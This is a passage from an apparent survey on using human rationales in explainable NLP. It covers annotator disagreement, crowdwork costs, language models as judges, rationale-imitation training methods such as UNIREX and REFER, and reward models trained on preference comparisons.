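If agreement between single raters (r) is 0.3, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.56, and averaging 24 gives 0.91. In practice the gain can be smaller. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations of what would have changed a model's answer and collected about 24 sets of ratings for each one. Individual raters agreed little, and even the averages were only modestly reliable. If "modest" means about 0.6, the formula gives an agreement between single raters of only about 0.06.

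When people really differ about a rationale, adding more raters makes the average score more precise but no better at describing any one rater's view. Muscato and colleagues asked five people of varied age, gender and nationality to score highlighted words in social media posts. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility scores were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average of 2.8 suggests a mediocre rationale, but two readers found it good and one found it irrelevant.

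Asking the annotators is one way to tell the two cases apart. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements. They had originally chosen identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. Most remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment, which the annotators usually recognised as valid.

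### Several good reasons, one gold rationale

If several reasons are equally right but a dataset records only one, a model will be penalised for giving another. *LiTEx* (2025) examines 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three human explanations of the same label. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict or knowledge of social norms. For 61.2 per cent of the items, the three explanations fell into more than one kind.

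Annotators can also mark the same words for different reasons. For one item, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Token F1 would count this as perfect agreement.

Annotators also disagree about which words to mark. Muscato and colleagues measured the overlap between different annotators' marked words as intersection over union. It was 0.35 for HateXplain, a set of English posts with three annotators each, and 0.67 for a Portuguese set with two experts per item. Alpha for the marked words was 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for the Portuguese set.

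Developers usually merge different people's rationales by majority vote. Suppose three people mark {acting, superb}, {superb} and {but, acting, superb} in the film review. The majority rationale is {acting, superb}, which doesn't show that only "superb" was unanimous. A *soft* rationale instead records the proportion of people who marked each word, which is 1 for "superb", 0.67 for "acting" and 0.33 for "but".

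Muscato and colleagues trained models on both versions, softening the labels in the same way. On HateXplain, the best soft version raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681. On the Portuguese set, where the experts agreed more, the same method lowered it from 0.745 to 0.655. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gain could be chance. Still, it makes sense that recording disagreement helps only when annotators disagree a fair amount.

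Gold rationales also vary in usefulness. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested a model on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. Its accuracy was 68 per cent with the full passage and 74 per cent with only the sentences that people had marked. But for about 7 per cent of all items, the model was right with the full passage and wrong with the human rationale alone. Deleting about 40 per cent of the marked words eliminated the advantage over the full passage, while adding as many irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. If a rationale is meant to help a model, annotators should probably mark too many words rather than too few, though human readers may prefer something shorter.

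### Whose reasons are recorded

The people who supply this data are a small, selected group. Wiegreffe and colleagues recruited in five English-speaking countries, and 14 people cast all 15,000 votes in their training and validation data for e-SNLI's task. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how language models' rationales affect plausibility judgements, used only people in the United States with a university degree and a near-perfect approval record on the recruitment site.

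When only a few people write the explanations, their individual habits matter. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, compared the explanations that annotators wrote for the same inference problems. One annotator based 54 per cent of their explanations on knowledge of how the world usually works, compared with 20 and 16 per cent for two others. If the first annotator had written most of a dataset, a model trained on it would learn that person's style of argument.

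Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, looked for differences in rationales between social groups. They recruited 744 people to label texts and mark the words that supported their labels. The recruits formed six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White), and one person from each group annotated each text. The researchers compared rationales only where all six people had chosen the same label, so as not to confuse disagreement about labels with disagreement about reasons. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to other people's, and young Black annotators' were among the least similar, especially on sentiment.

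They then extracted rationales from 16 models. On the two sentiment datasets, these generally matched older annotators better than younger ones, except that they matched young White annotators better on film reviews. The average gap in token F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was about 0.05, while the average score was 0.29. The models therefore matched no group well, and the differences between groups were modest by comparison. These differences would still bias a training objective that rewards overlap with whichever group supplies the gold rationales.

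Quality control can narrow the range of opinion further. Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded and replaced the work of anyone who was unreasonably fast, or whose removal substantially improved alpha. The second rule catches careless raters, but it can also remove careful raters with unusual views. It also probably made the published agreement figures higher than an unfiltered group would have produced.

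Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose their own labels because people are poor at explaining other people's choices. Most datasets instead supply the label and ask for a justification. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* points out that even people explaining their own choice may not know what caused it. A gold rationale is therefore best understood as a reason someone found presentable, which is acceptable for training models to give plausible rationales, rather than as a record of how that person decided.

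### Writing, marking, rating and comparing

The format of the rating task affects the results enough to change a developer's conclusions. When raters saw GPT-3's and ECQA's explanations side by side, neither had a clear advantage. When they judged each explanation separately, GPT-3's scored 0.5 for acceptability and ECQA's 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. ECQA's explanations contained more new information but were much less grammatical. Perhaps the extra information stands out in a direct comparison, while bad grammar is more noticeable when an explanation appears alone.

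Instructions also affect which words annotators mark. In e-SNLI, the instructions differed for each label, so the pattern of marked words can reveal the label. Carton and colleagues think this is probably why a model trained on those words was almost 100 per cent accurate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that people should judge explanations instead of writing them, because this is cheaper and quicker and makes the data easier to check. They paid $15 an hour, and the median times when the tasks were new to the workers were as follows:

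| Task | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two explanations | about 30 seconds | $0.12 |
| Answer several questions about one explanation | about 1 minute | $0.25 |
| Accept or reject five explanations | 35–39 seconds | $0.20 |

A single yes/no vote therefore costs 4 cents, and the roughly 30,000 votes in their training and validation data cost about $1,200, not counting fees and qualifying tests. At this price, the training run with 500,000 judgements, estimated earlier at $83,000, would cost $20,000.

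Judging is not always cheaper than writing, however. Wiegreffe and colleagues sampled five GPT-3 explanations for each item and collected three votes on each explanation, which costs $0.60 per item. At least one of the five won unanimous approval for 79.5 per cent of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2 per cent of inference items, so each item with an accepted explanation costs about $0.75 in the first case and $1.17 in the second. The same money would pay someone to write for three minutes or almost five minutes. Most people could write a sentence or two in that time, although someone would then have to check the result. Judging has a clearer advantage if the votes can train a filter that replaces the raters, as they did in this study, or if the model usually succeeds at the first attempt. With a 90 per cent acceptance rate, three votes on one attempt would cost about $0.13 per accepted rationale.

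The evidence that judging rationales is more consistent is weaker. Alpha for acceptability ranged from 0.04 for ECQA's explanations to 0.52 for GPT-3's explanations of inference problems. For marked words, both hate speech datasets had an alpha near or above the top of that range. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people don't seem to agree more when they judge rationales than when they mark them. Votes are useful in practice because developers can combine them and spot unreliable raters. Developers can do much the same with marked words, but they can't average written explanations.

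### Language models as annotators

A language model costs less than a crowdworker and doesn't get tired, so many researchers now use one to supply judgements or rationales. As judges, these models often rank explanations in roughly the same order as people. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, found a rank correlation of 0.693 between a model's ratings and people's, but don't consider the model's ratings a direct substitute for human ones. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared 14 models with 216 people who rated explanations of film recommendations. The models agreed moderately with people on rankings but poorly on scores. Neither the models nor the people reliably noticed false statements, so replacing one with the other wouldn't solve that problem.

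Models can also agree with each other where people don't. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares three model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models were almost unanimous on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair, and people largely agreed with them. The human raters were never unanimous on whether an explanation was suitably brief, while the models judged about 90 per cent of the explanations brief enough. A developer who relied on the models would get consistent ratings of brevity and no sign that readers disagree.

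Model judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two model judges' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.862, but a third model's ratings were unrelated to either, and no judge's scores correlated significantly with those in a human study. Models also have difficulty in specialist fields. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports at best fair agreement between models and one legal expert on 30 court documents, and the models often judged the same document inconsistently.

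Other projects use language models to produce rationales. For medical coding, where a system assigns standard diagnosis codes to patient records, *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) found that a language model's rationales matched human annotations better than the other machine-made rationales it tested. *Learning to Explain* (2026) used a language model to mark words in film reviews, guided by 30 human examples, and kept only the reviews the model had labelled correctly. This avoids rationales for wrong labels, but it also removes the reviews that were hardest for the model, where a good rationale might be most useful.

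Developers may not need many human rationales if their main goal is accuracy. In one experiment in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), a model learned first from human rationales and then from rewards for correct answers. It reached 91.8 per cent accuracy with 1,000 rationales and 92.3 per cent with 10,000. The experiment did not measure whether anyone found the rationales convincing.

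## What happens when a model is trained to imitate human rationales?

Gold rationales remove most of the obstacles to training on human judgement. People mark the words once, and a computer can compare those fixed marks with the extractor's output at every training step. The extractor is trained to predict which words a person marked, and it learns this well, sometimes from a few dozen examples. It is much less certain that readers then understand the model better, or that the task model depends on the words its extractor highlights.

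### Predicting the marked words

For each word, the extractor outputs a probability p that an annotator marked it. Let r be 1 if the annotator did mark the word and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is *binary cross-entropy*:

> loss = − sum over all words of [r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)]

A marked word therefore adds −log p to the loss, and an unmarked word adds −log(1 − p). Suppose the extractor scores the film review as follows, and the gold rationale is {acting, superb}:

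| Word | Marked? | p | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | Yes | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.1 |
| acting | Yes | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.4 |
| drags | No | 0.7 | 1.20 | +0.7 |
| the other five | No | 0.1 each | 0.53 together | +0.1 each |
| Total | | | 2.35 | |

The last column gives p − r, the slope of the loss with respect to the word's raw score a, where p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the score of "drags" most and raises the score of "acting". "Superb" and "drags" are still the two highest-scoring words, but that doesn't matter for training because the loss compares scores with marks directly, without an abrupt keep-or-drop choice that would block the gradient.

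The loss needs terms for both marked and unmarked words, but Chan and colleagues print only the term for marked words in their description of UNIREX, and their appendix repeats the formula. Taken literally, the formula gives the review a loss of 0.62 with no penalty for "drags", and an extractor could reduce the loss to zero by marking every word. The omission is probably a slip in the notation, because they describe the task as binary classification of every word, and their trained extractors rank marked words well above unmarked ones. They also offer a linear alternative that penalises both kinds of error by adding up the raw scores of the unmarked words and subtracting those of the marked ones.

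Binary cross-entropy is still the standard choice. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral themes in text, uses it to train a word selector and adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring words' scores. If the penalty is the sum of absolute differences and the scores are 0.6 for "acting", 0.1 for "is" and 0.9 for "superb", the penalty is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Training would then favour the whole phrase "acting is superb", which most readers would probably prefer too.

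### Training the answer and the rationale together

Learning to copy marks does nothing to connect the extractor to the task model. UNIREX tries to make that connection by training both models on one combined loss:

> total loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The plausibility loss is the word-level loss above, and the three α values set how much each goal counts. There are two main versions. One uses separate language models for the task and the extraction. The other has a single shared encoder, which turns the text into numbers, followed by a small output layer (a "head") for each job. The losses update different parts:

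| Loss | Separate models | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task model | Encoder and task head |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Task model | Encoder and task head |
| Plausibility | Extractor | Encoder and extractor head |

When the extractor and the task model are separate, the extractor learns only from human annotations. The faithfulness losses can't change which words it picks, so they change the task model until it depends on those words. The rationale comes from people and the model is trained to fit it, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

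One of the paper's ablations (experiments that swap or remove one component) suggests how far this fitting can go. Chan and colleagues trained task models with the faithfulness losses on SST, a set of film-review sentences, using four fixed sources of rationales. Comprehensiveness was 0.171 with random words, 0.232 with gold rationales and 0.242 with inverted gold rationales, which treat the unmarked words as important. It was 0.292 with integrated gradients, which calculates each word's importance from the slopes of the model's output. By this measure, the model came to depend on the words people had left unmarked about as much as on the ones they had marked. Sufficiency scores, where lower is better, did differ, at 0.249 for gold rationales and 0.357 for inverted ones.

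The next table compares extractors trained on plausibility alone with ones trained on plausibility and faithfulness, using separate models in both cases.

| Dataset | AUPRC, plausibility only | AUPRC, both | Comprehensiveness, plausibility only | Comprehensiveness, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| Full film reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.024 | 0.283 |
| CoS-E | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.180 | 0.293 |
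| MultiRC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| e-SNLI | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.311 | 0.335 |

Training an extractor on human rationales clearly teaches it to choose words as people do. Integrated gradients, which is not trained on human marks, reached an AUPRC of only 0.50 on SST. But on full film reviews, where the plausibility-only extractor matched people almost perfectly, deleting the words it chose hardly changed the task model's confidence, which suggests that the model did not rely much on them. Adding the faithfulness losses helped a great deal on three datasets, though the result for full reviews varied widely between training runs, and it made little difference on MultiRC and e-SNLI. Accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 94.9 to 93.8 per cent on SST.

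The extractor also needs few gold rationales. AUPRC was still around 0.75 when only 35 of SST's 6,920 training sentences (0.5 per cent) were annotated. Chan and colleagues fill half of each training batch with annotated sentences, so the model sees each of the 35 about 200 times as often as each unannotated sentence. They found a similar pattern on CoS-E. If 35 sentences are nearly enough, a developer could have several careful people mark each one, which would help with the unreliable data that crowdwork often produces.

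A language model can supply rationales for a dataset that has no gold ones. *Learning to Explain* chose its annotator by comparing the words that four language models marked in HateXplain posts with the words people had marked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people most closely, and it then marked 2,426 training sentences from CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical. The researchers also marked 30 CoLA examples by hand, which is an important check because agreement with people about hate speech is only indirect evidence of agreement about grammar.

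### What the user study measured

In the UNIREX user study, people guessed a model's label from highlighted words. The study also tested gold rationales and sentences with no highlighting. In a separate task, people saw the model's label and rated how well the highlighted words fitted it, from 1 to 5.

| Highlights | Correct answer to the guess | Guessed correctly | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The sentence's true label | 92.0% | – |
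| Gold rationale | The sentence's true label | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate models | The model's label | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | The model's label | 41.2% | 2.97 |

The top two rows don't come from a model. People recognised the sentiment of a plain sentence 92.0 per cent of the time, and 81.2 per cent of the time when it carried another person's highlights. The true label counted as the correct answer in this condition, so Chan and colleagues can't be right to attribute the shortfall with gold rationales to the difference between the true label and the model's label. Perhaps the highlights, together with the request to guess what a model had said, made people doubt sentences they would otherwise have understood.

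UNIREX's 83.6 per cent is also lower than a reasonable estimate of how people would score without highlights. Its task model labels about 94 per cent of SST sentences correctly. If people recognise the sentiment 92 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they would match the model's label about 87 per cent of the time. The study therefore offers no evidence that UNIREX's highlights help people predict the model's label, though it does suggest that people find them about as fitting as human ones.

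For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P predicted "positive" while highlighting much the same words as the gold rationale, and all five annotators gave the fit a 1. But people matched A2R+P's predictions only 41.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A2R+P labels 81.3 per cent of the full test set correctly, so it should have got 9 or 10 of the study's 50 sentences wrong. To produce such a low match rate, it would have needed to get around 30 wrong, and the choice of sentences is very unlikely to have caused that by chance. It is safer to use the study as proof that this kind of failure happens than as an estimate of how often.

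Small differences in the table mean little because agreement between annotators was low. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as alpha does, was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.16 for the ratings of fit and 0.13 for people's confidence in their guesses.

### Letting the task model correct the extractor

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) also trains the extractor's scores on the faithfulness losses, using a gradient method called AIMLE. The extractor selects its top-scoring words, and backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each word were more or less present. AIMLE adjusts the scores accordingly, selects again, and uses the difference between the two selections as the gradient.

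The two highest-scoring words in the earlier table are "superb" and "drags". Suppose the task model would do better with "acting" than with "drags", and the adjustment is large enough to swap them. The second selection is then "acting" and "superb". Training lowers the score of "drags", raises that of "acting" and leaves that of "superb" unchanged. The method also adds random noise to the scores, so even an adjustment too small to cause a swap by itself has some effect over many steps.

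The gains on e-SNLI were large compared with the same system without the plausibility and faithfulness losses:

| REFER on e-SNLI | Task loss only | All losses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| AUPRC | 0.211 | 0.869 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.059 |

UNIREX's two main versions have about the same AUPRC and comprehensiveness on this dataset, but their sufficiency is much worse, at about 0.35. The end-to-end gradient is a likely reason, but other differences between the papers could also be responsible.

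Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also split the results by whether the model's answer was right. Token F1 was 0.80 for right answers and 0.70 for wrong ones, so when the model gets the answer wrong, it still highlights mostly the words people chose to justify the right one. Sufficiency was worse for wrong answers (0.157, compared with 0.049 for right ones), and they conclude that the model doesn't rely strongly on the human-like words when it makes a mistake. But comprehensiveness was similar (0.306 for wrong answers and 0.331 for right ones), so deleting those words still affected the model's predictions. The model may instead have used the right words and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, which is easy to do in e-SNLI because the same words can often support more than one label.

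Imitation transferred only partly to new text. On 50 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset with a wider range of writing, AUPRC fell to 0.445. Imitation also didn't improve accuracy, which went from 74.7 to 74.1 per cent on MNLI and from 67.1 to 66.1 per cent on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The model evidently still relied on those shortcuts after learning to highlight what people highlight.

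### Changing the model and keeping the explanation method

Other methods train the task model to bring existing importance scores closer to human rationales, without training an extractor. For example, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats attention weights as the rationale and adds their mean squared difference from the human marks to the task loss. It applies this term only to posts labelled offensive or hateful, because nobody marked words in the normal ones.

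This requires deciding which attention weights count as the explanation. The original method takes those of a special token that summarises the text, while Muscato and colleagues also tried averaging over every word. *Less Is Moral* mixes the model's own attention with the trained selector's output:

> attention used = (1 − α) × model's own attention + α × selector's output

Training sets α as well, so the model can end up mostly ignoring the human-like part if it doesn't help with the task.

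Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, avoid having to choose. Their *contrastive* loss doesn't contain an explanation method, so it works with any of them. The model reads the gold rationale by itself, and then reads a few random selections of words from the same text. The loss is low if the gold rationale gives the correct label a higher score than the random selections do:

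> contrastive loss = −log [exp(score from gold rationale) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the gold and random selections]

If the raw score for "positive" is 2.0 from {acting, superb}, 0.5 from {the, plot} and −1.0 from {drags, is}, the loss is 0.24. If all three selections gave the same score, the loss would be 1.10.

Developers still have to choose how much weight to give this loss relative to the ordinary one. Resck and colleagues trained models with many weightings and looked for those where neither accuracy nor plausibility could improve without the other getting worse. They tested three models on each of three datasets, measuring plausibility as the AUPRC of LIME's explanations. In eight of the nine cases, AUPRC rose by 0.004 to 0.025 and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In the ninth, a simple word-frequency model on HateXplain, AUPRC rose by 0.070 but accuracy fell by more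 than 9 points.

These gains are small, and probably overstated, because Resck and colleagues picked the nine models by hand after seeing their test results. On film reviews, one model's AUPRC rose from about 0.114 to 0.119, whereas UNIREX's trained extractor reaches 0.94. The gap makes sense because an extractor can learn to reproduce human marks directly, while the contrastive loss has to change what the task model depends on and rely on a fixed method to detect that change.

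That indirectness is also the main argument for the method. Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility because an explainer trained to convince people may give reasons that aren't the model's. Resck and colleagues reply that they never train the explainer, so a more human-like explanation should reflect a real change in the model. This holds only as far as LIME identifies the model's reasons accurately, which they acknowledge is an assumption. Their claim that a user study would be redundant because annotators have already marked the words is less convincing. A2R+P's rationales also matched the annotators' marks, but readers still found that the rationales didn't fit the model's answers.

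### Whether imitation improves the answers

Developers often hope that showing a model the right reasons will also lead it to more right answers. Carton and colleagues tested this with a system that selects words and then predicts from them. Plain imitation was disappointing:

| Accuracy | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, reads everything | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Selects words, no gold rationales | 67.2% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
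| Selects words, plain cross-entropy on gold rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best modified version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

The modified versions no longer treat every word equally. Carton and colleagues had found that leaving out a marked word does more damage than including an irrelevant one, so they multiply the loss on marked words by up to 5. In the film review, a weight of 5 changes the slope for "acting" from −0.4 to −2.0 and leaves "drags" at +0.7, so training now pushes harder to add the missed word than to remove the wrong one. For MultiRC and FEVER, the best versions also select whole sentences. In all three best versions, the predictor sees the full text with the selected words tagged as important, so it can still use a word that wasn't selected.

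On MultiRC, these changes raised recall from 52.9 to 78.4 per cent, but precision only from 41.5 to 44.9. More than half of the text selected by the most accurate version was therefore left unmarked by annotators. That is fine for accuracy, but a reader might find such a rationale long-winded. Because the model tags words instead of hiding the rest, its prediction is also no longer guaranteed to come from the rationale alone. The best version was chosen from 72 combinations of settings on MultiRC, and its small gain on e-SNLI wasn't statistically significant.

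Another idea was to train only on gold rationales from which the model could predict the correct label. This didn't help on MultiRC and reduced accuracy on the other two datasets, perhaps because it left less data to learn from.

Even when gold rationales improve accuracy, the same effort might improve it more if spent on labelling new examples. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 99,125 passages that cancer data specialists had highlighted in pathology reports to justify a diagnosis of where a cancer began. A basic model trained on 87,252 reports was 88.5 per cent accurate. Adding 96,679 highlighted passages as extra training examples raised accuracy to 88.8 per cent, while adding the same number of new labelled reports raised it to 90.3 per cent. In preliminary tests,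 using the highlights as word-level labels or to guide attention worked less well than using them as extra examples.

Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. Highlighting a passage may take less time than labelling a new report, since the specialist has already read the text, so the comparison may somewhat understate the value of rationales. But the highlights also improved explainability only slightly, as measured by how much of the human rationale the model's explanation covered.

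### Imitating written explanations

For free-text rationales, imitation means training a language model to reproduce a gold rationale token by token:

> loss = − sum over all tokens of log(probability of the gold token, given the input and the earlier gold tokens)

This loss is differentiable and simple to compute, but it measures wording. For example, if the gold rationale is "Superb acting makes up for a slow plot" and each word is one token, two models that give the first seven words a probability of 0.9 each and "plot" a probability of 0.1 both have a loss of 7 × 0.105 + 2.303, or about 3.04. One model might put the remaining 0.9 on "story" and the other on "boat". Readers would accept "a slow story" and be baffled by "a slow boat", but the loss is identical because, for the last word, it depends only on the probability of "plot".

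A model can still learn to write good explanations this way if it has enough good examples. Having people write those examples is expensive, so Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) collected theirs automatically in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*. *Distant supervision* means training on data from another source, such as a related task, instead of annotations people wrote for the task itself. Their model is given a claim about a scene and a new piece of information that makes the claim more or less likely, and it has to explain why. For example, if the claim is that some people are in a work meeting, learning that they are in a conference room makes it more likely.

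They generated candidate explanations by prompting GPT-2 for definitions and relationships, querying a model of everyday cause and effect, and reusing a model trained on e-SNLI's human explanations. A classifier then kept the 10 per cent of candidates that best supported the correct label. This produced more than 730,000 training examples, but crowdworkers who checked a sample judged that only about 9 per cent of the explanations for strengthening information and 12 per cent of those for weakening information were explanatory.

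Brahman and colleagues trained two language models on this data and had three crowdworkers judge 200 outputs from each. BLEU measures how many short runs of words an output shares with the reference explanations.

| Model | BLEU | Relevant | Factually correct | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, strengthening | 13.2 | 80.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| BART, weakening | (same) | 80.5% | 58.0% | 33.0% |
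| GPT2-XL, strengthening | 33.0 | 33.5% | 52.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT2-XL, weakening | (same) | 60.0% | 45.5% | 4.5% |

GPT2-XL's rationales were much closer to the references in wording but explained almost nothing. Most of the references were poor, so resembling them was hardly an advantage, but a developer who looked only at BLEU would have wrongly chosen GPT2-XL.

BART did much better than its own training data, but this is less encouraging because nearly all its successful explanations followed a few templates. Brahman and colleagues found this pattern in the 160 BART explanations that crowdworkers had accepted as explanatory. Of the explanations for strengthening information, 65 per cent had the form "X implies Y". Of those for weakening information, a third had the form "Something cannot be X and Y at the same time". Fixed phrases like these are the easiest to predict, so a loss that scores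 wording favours them.

BART could fill in the templates because its input included the correct label. Given a wrong label, it would presumably have produced the opposite template just as easily. When the models had to predict the label as well as explain it, crowdworkers judged only 1 to 8.5 per cent of the rationales explanatory.

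## Can a trained judge stand in for people?

A *learned judge* avoids most of the cost of human feedback. Developers collect a few thousand human judgements once, train a model to predict them, and use it to score every new rationale during training. Unlike a gold rationale, a judge can give a high score to a reason that no annotator thought of. But it has to predict people's verdicts on rationales it wasn't trained on, and it needs enough information to do so.

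### Judges trained on ratings

The acceptability filter that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained on yes/no votes is a simple example of a trained judge. When GPT-3 wrote one explanation per item, always choosing the most likely next token, all three raters accepted it for 46.3 per cent of CommonsenseQA items and 31.5 per cent of SNLI items. (SNLI contains the inference problems that e-SNLI explains.) Adding four randomly sampled explanations per item raised the share with at least one unanimously accepted explanation to 79.5 per cent for CommonsenseQA and 51.2 per cent for SNLI. GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation, but a judge was needed to pick it out.

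The filter is a 3-billion-parameter language model that takes an item, its correct label and an explanation as input, and outputs the probability that people would accept the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues collected about 19,000 votes per task and trained the filter on most of them with cross-entropy. The filter then chose one of five explanations for each test item, and a choice counted as correct if all three raters had accepted that explanation.

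| How the explanation is chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| The one GPT-3 considered most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

When an item had a unanimously accepted explanation, the filter picked one about three-quarters of the time. That is useful, but only 7 to 8 percentage points better than relying on GPT-3's own probabilities. In the second row, a filter given neither the question nor the answer still did far better than chance, so some of what makes people accept an explanation must be its style or general truth. A model trained against such a judge could improve those without giving better reasons.

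The full filter did select for more than polish. Where it replaced GPT-3's most likely explanation, raters found that its choices more often added new information and supported the label, although they were less grammatical. When raters compared GPT-3's explanations directly with human ones, the filter raised how often they preferred GPT-3's from 45.7 to 70.1 per cent for ECQA, but only from 40.7 to 43.2 per cent for e-SNLI.

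Such a judge is also cheap to train. With one vote per explanation instead of the consensus of three, the filter needs about 5,000 votes, which cost $200 at 4 cents each. Its accuracy was then 57.4 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 38.5 per cent on SNLI. When new raters judged the SNLI test explanations, the filter again found an accepted explanation for about three-quarters of the items that had one, so it hadn't just learned the original raters' preferences.

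A judge can also decide when to withhold an explanation. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, which judges explanations that give importance scores to a model's input features, such as an applicant's income. A classifier takes these scores and computed measures of faithfulness and stability as input. If it predicts that the explanation is poor, the system withholds both the explanation and the model's prediction and passes the case to a person.

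The researchers measure REX by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. On five datasets where a program had generated the quality labels from fixed rules, REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99. It was also tested on human ratings, with five people rating each of 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates whether a football shot will become a goal. There it scored only 0.64, though the best alternative reached just 0.53. The researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed, so even 0.64 may overstate how well REX works.

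One likely reason is that REX's classifier doesn't take the shot itself as input. "Distance to goal" should raise the predicted probability for a close shot and lower it for a distant one. The raters could check this against a picture of the players' positions, but the classifier had only the importance scores. It also had at most 420 labelled explanations to learn from. Good results on simulated judgements are therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will predict real ones.

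### Judges trained on comparisons

Developers can also ask which of two rationales is better, which avoids the problem that some raters mark more generously than others. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that each rationale has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other:

> probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

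The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it assigns to the preference people expressed. The gap in the table is the preferred rationale's score minus the other's.

| Gap | Predicted preference | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | −0.27 |
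| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Training raises the preferred rationale's score relative to the other's in every pair, most strongly when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The trained model can score rationales that nobody has compared, and PPO can use these scores as its reward.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the input leaves both the predicted preferences and the best trained model unchanged. A high score may therefore belong to the better of two bad rationales. This doesn't matter for improving a model, but a system like REX, which has to decide whether an explanation is good enough to show, needs ratings. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, which made up between 10 and 35 per cent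 of the verdicts when Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters compared GPT-3's explanations with crowdsourced ones.

In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models should learn from whole ranked lists. They gave each e-SNLI item five explanations, ranging from a human one to nonsense, and trained reward models with several losses. The model trained with regression, which minimises the squared error on each score, gave all five explanations nearly the same score, and PPO never converged with that model as the reward. PPO converged in 3,200 steps with a Bradley–Terry reward and in 1,000 with ListNet, which compares the model's scores for the whole list with the target scores. ListNet put 87 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 62 per cent for regression.

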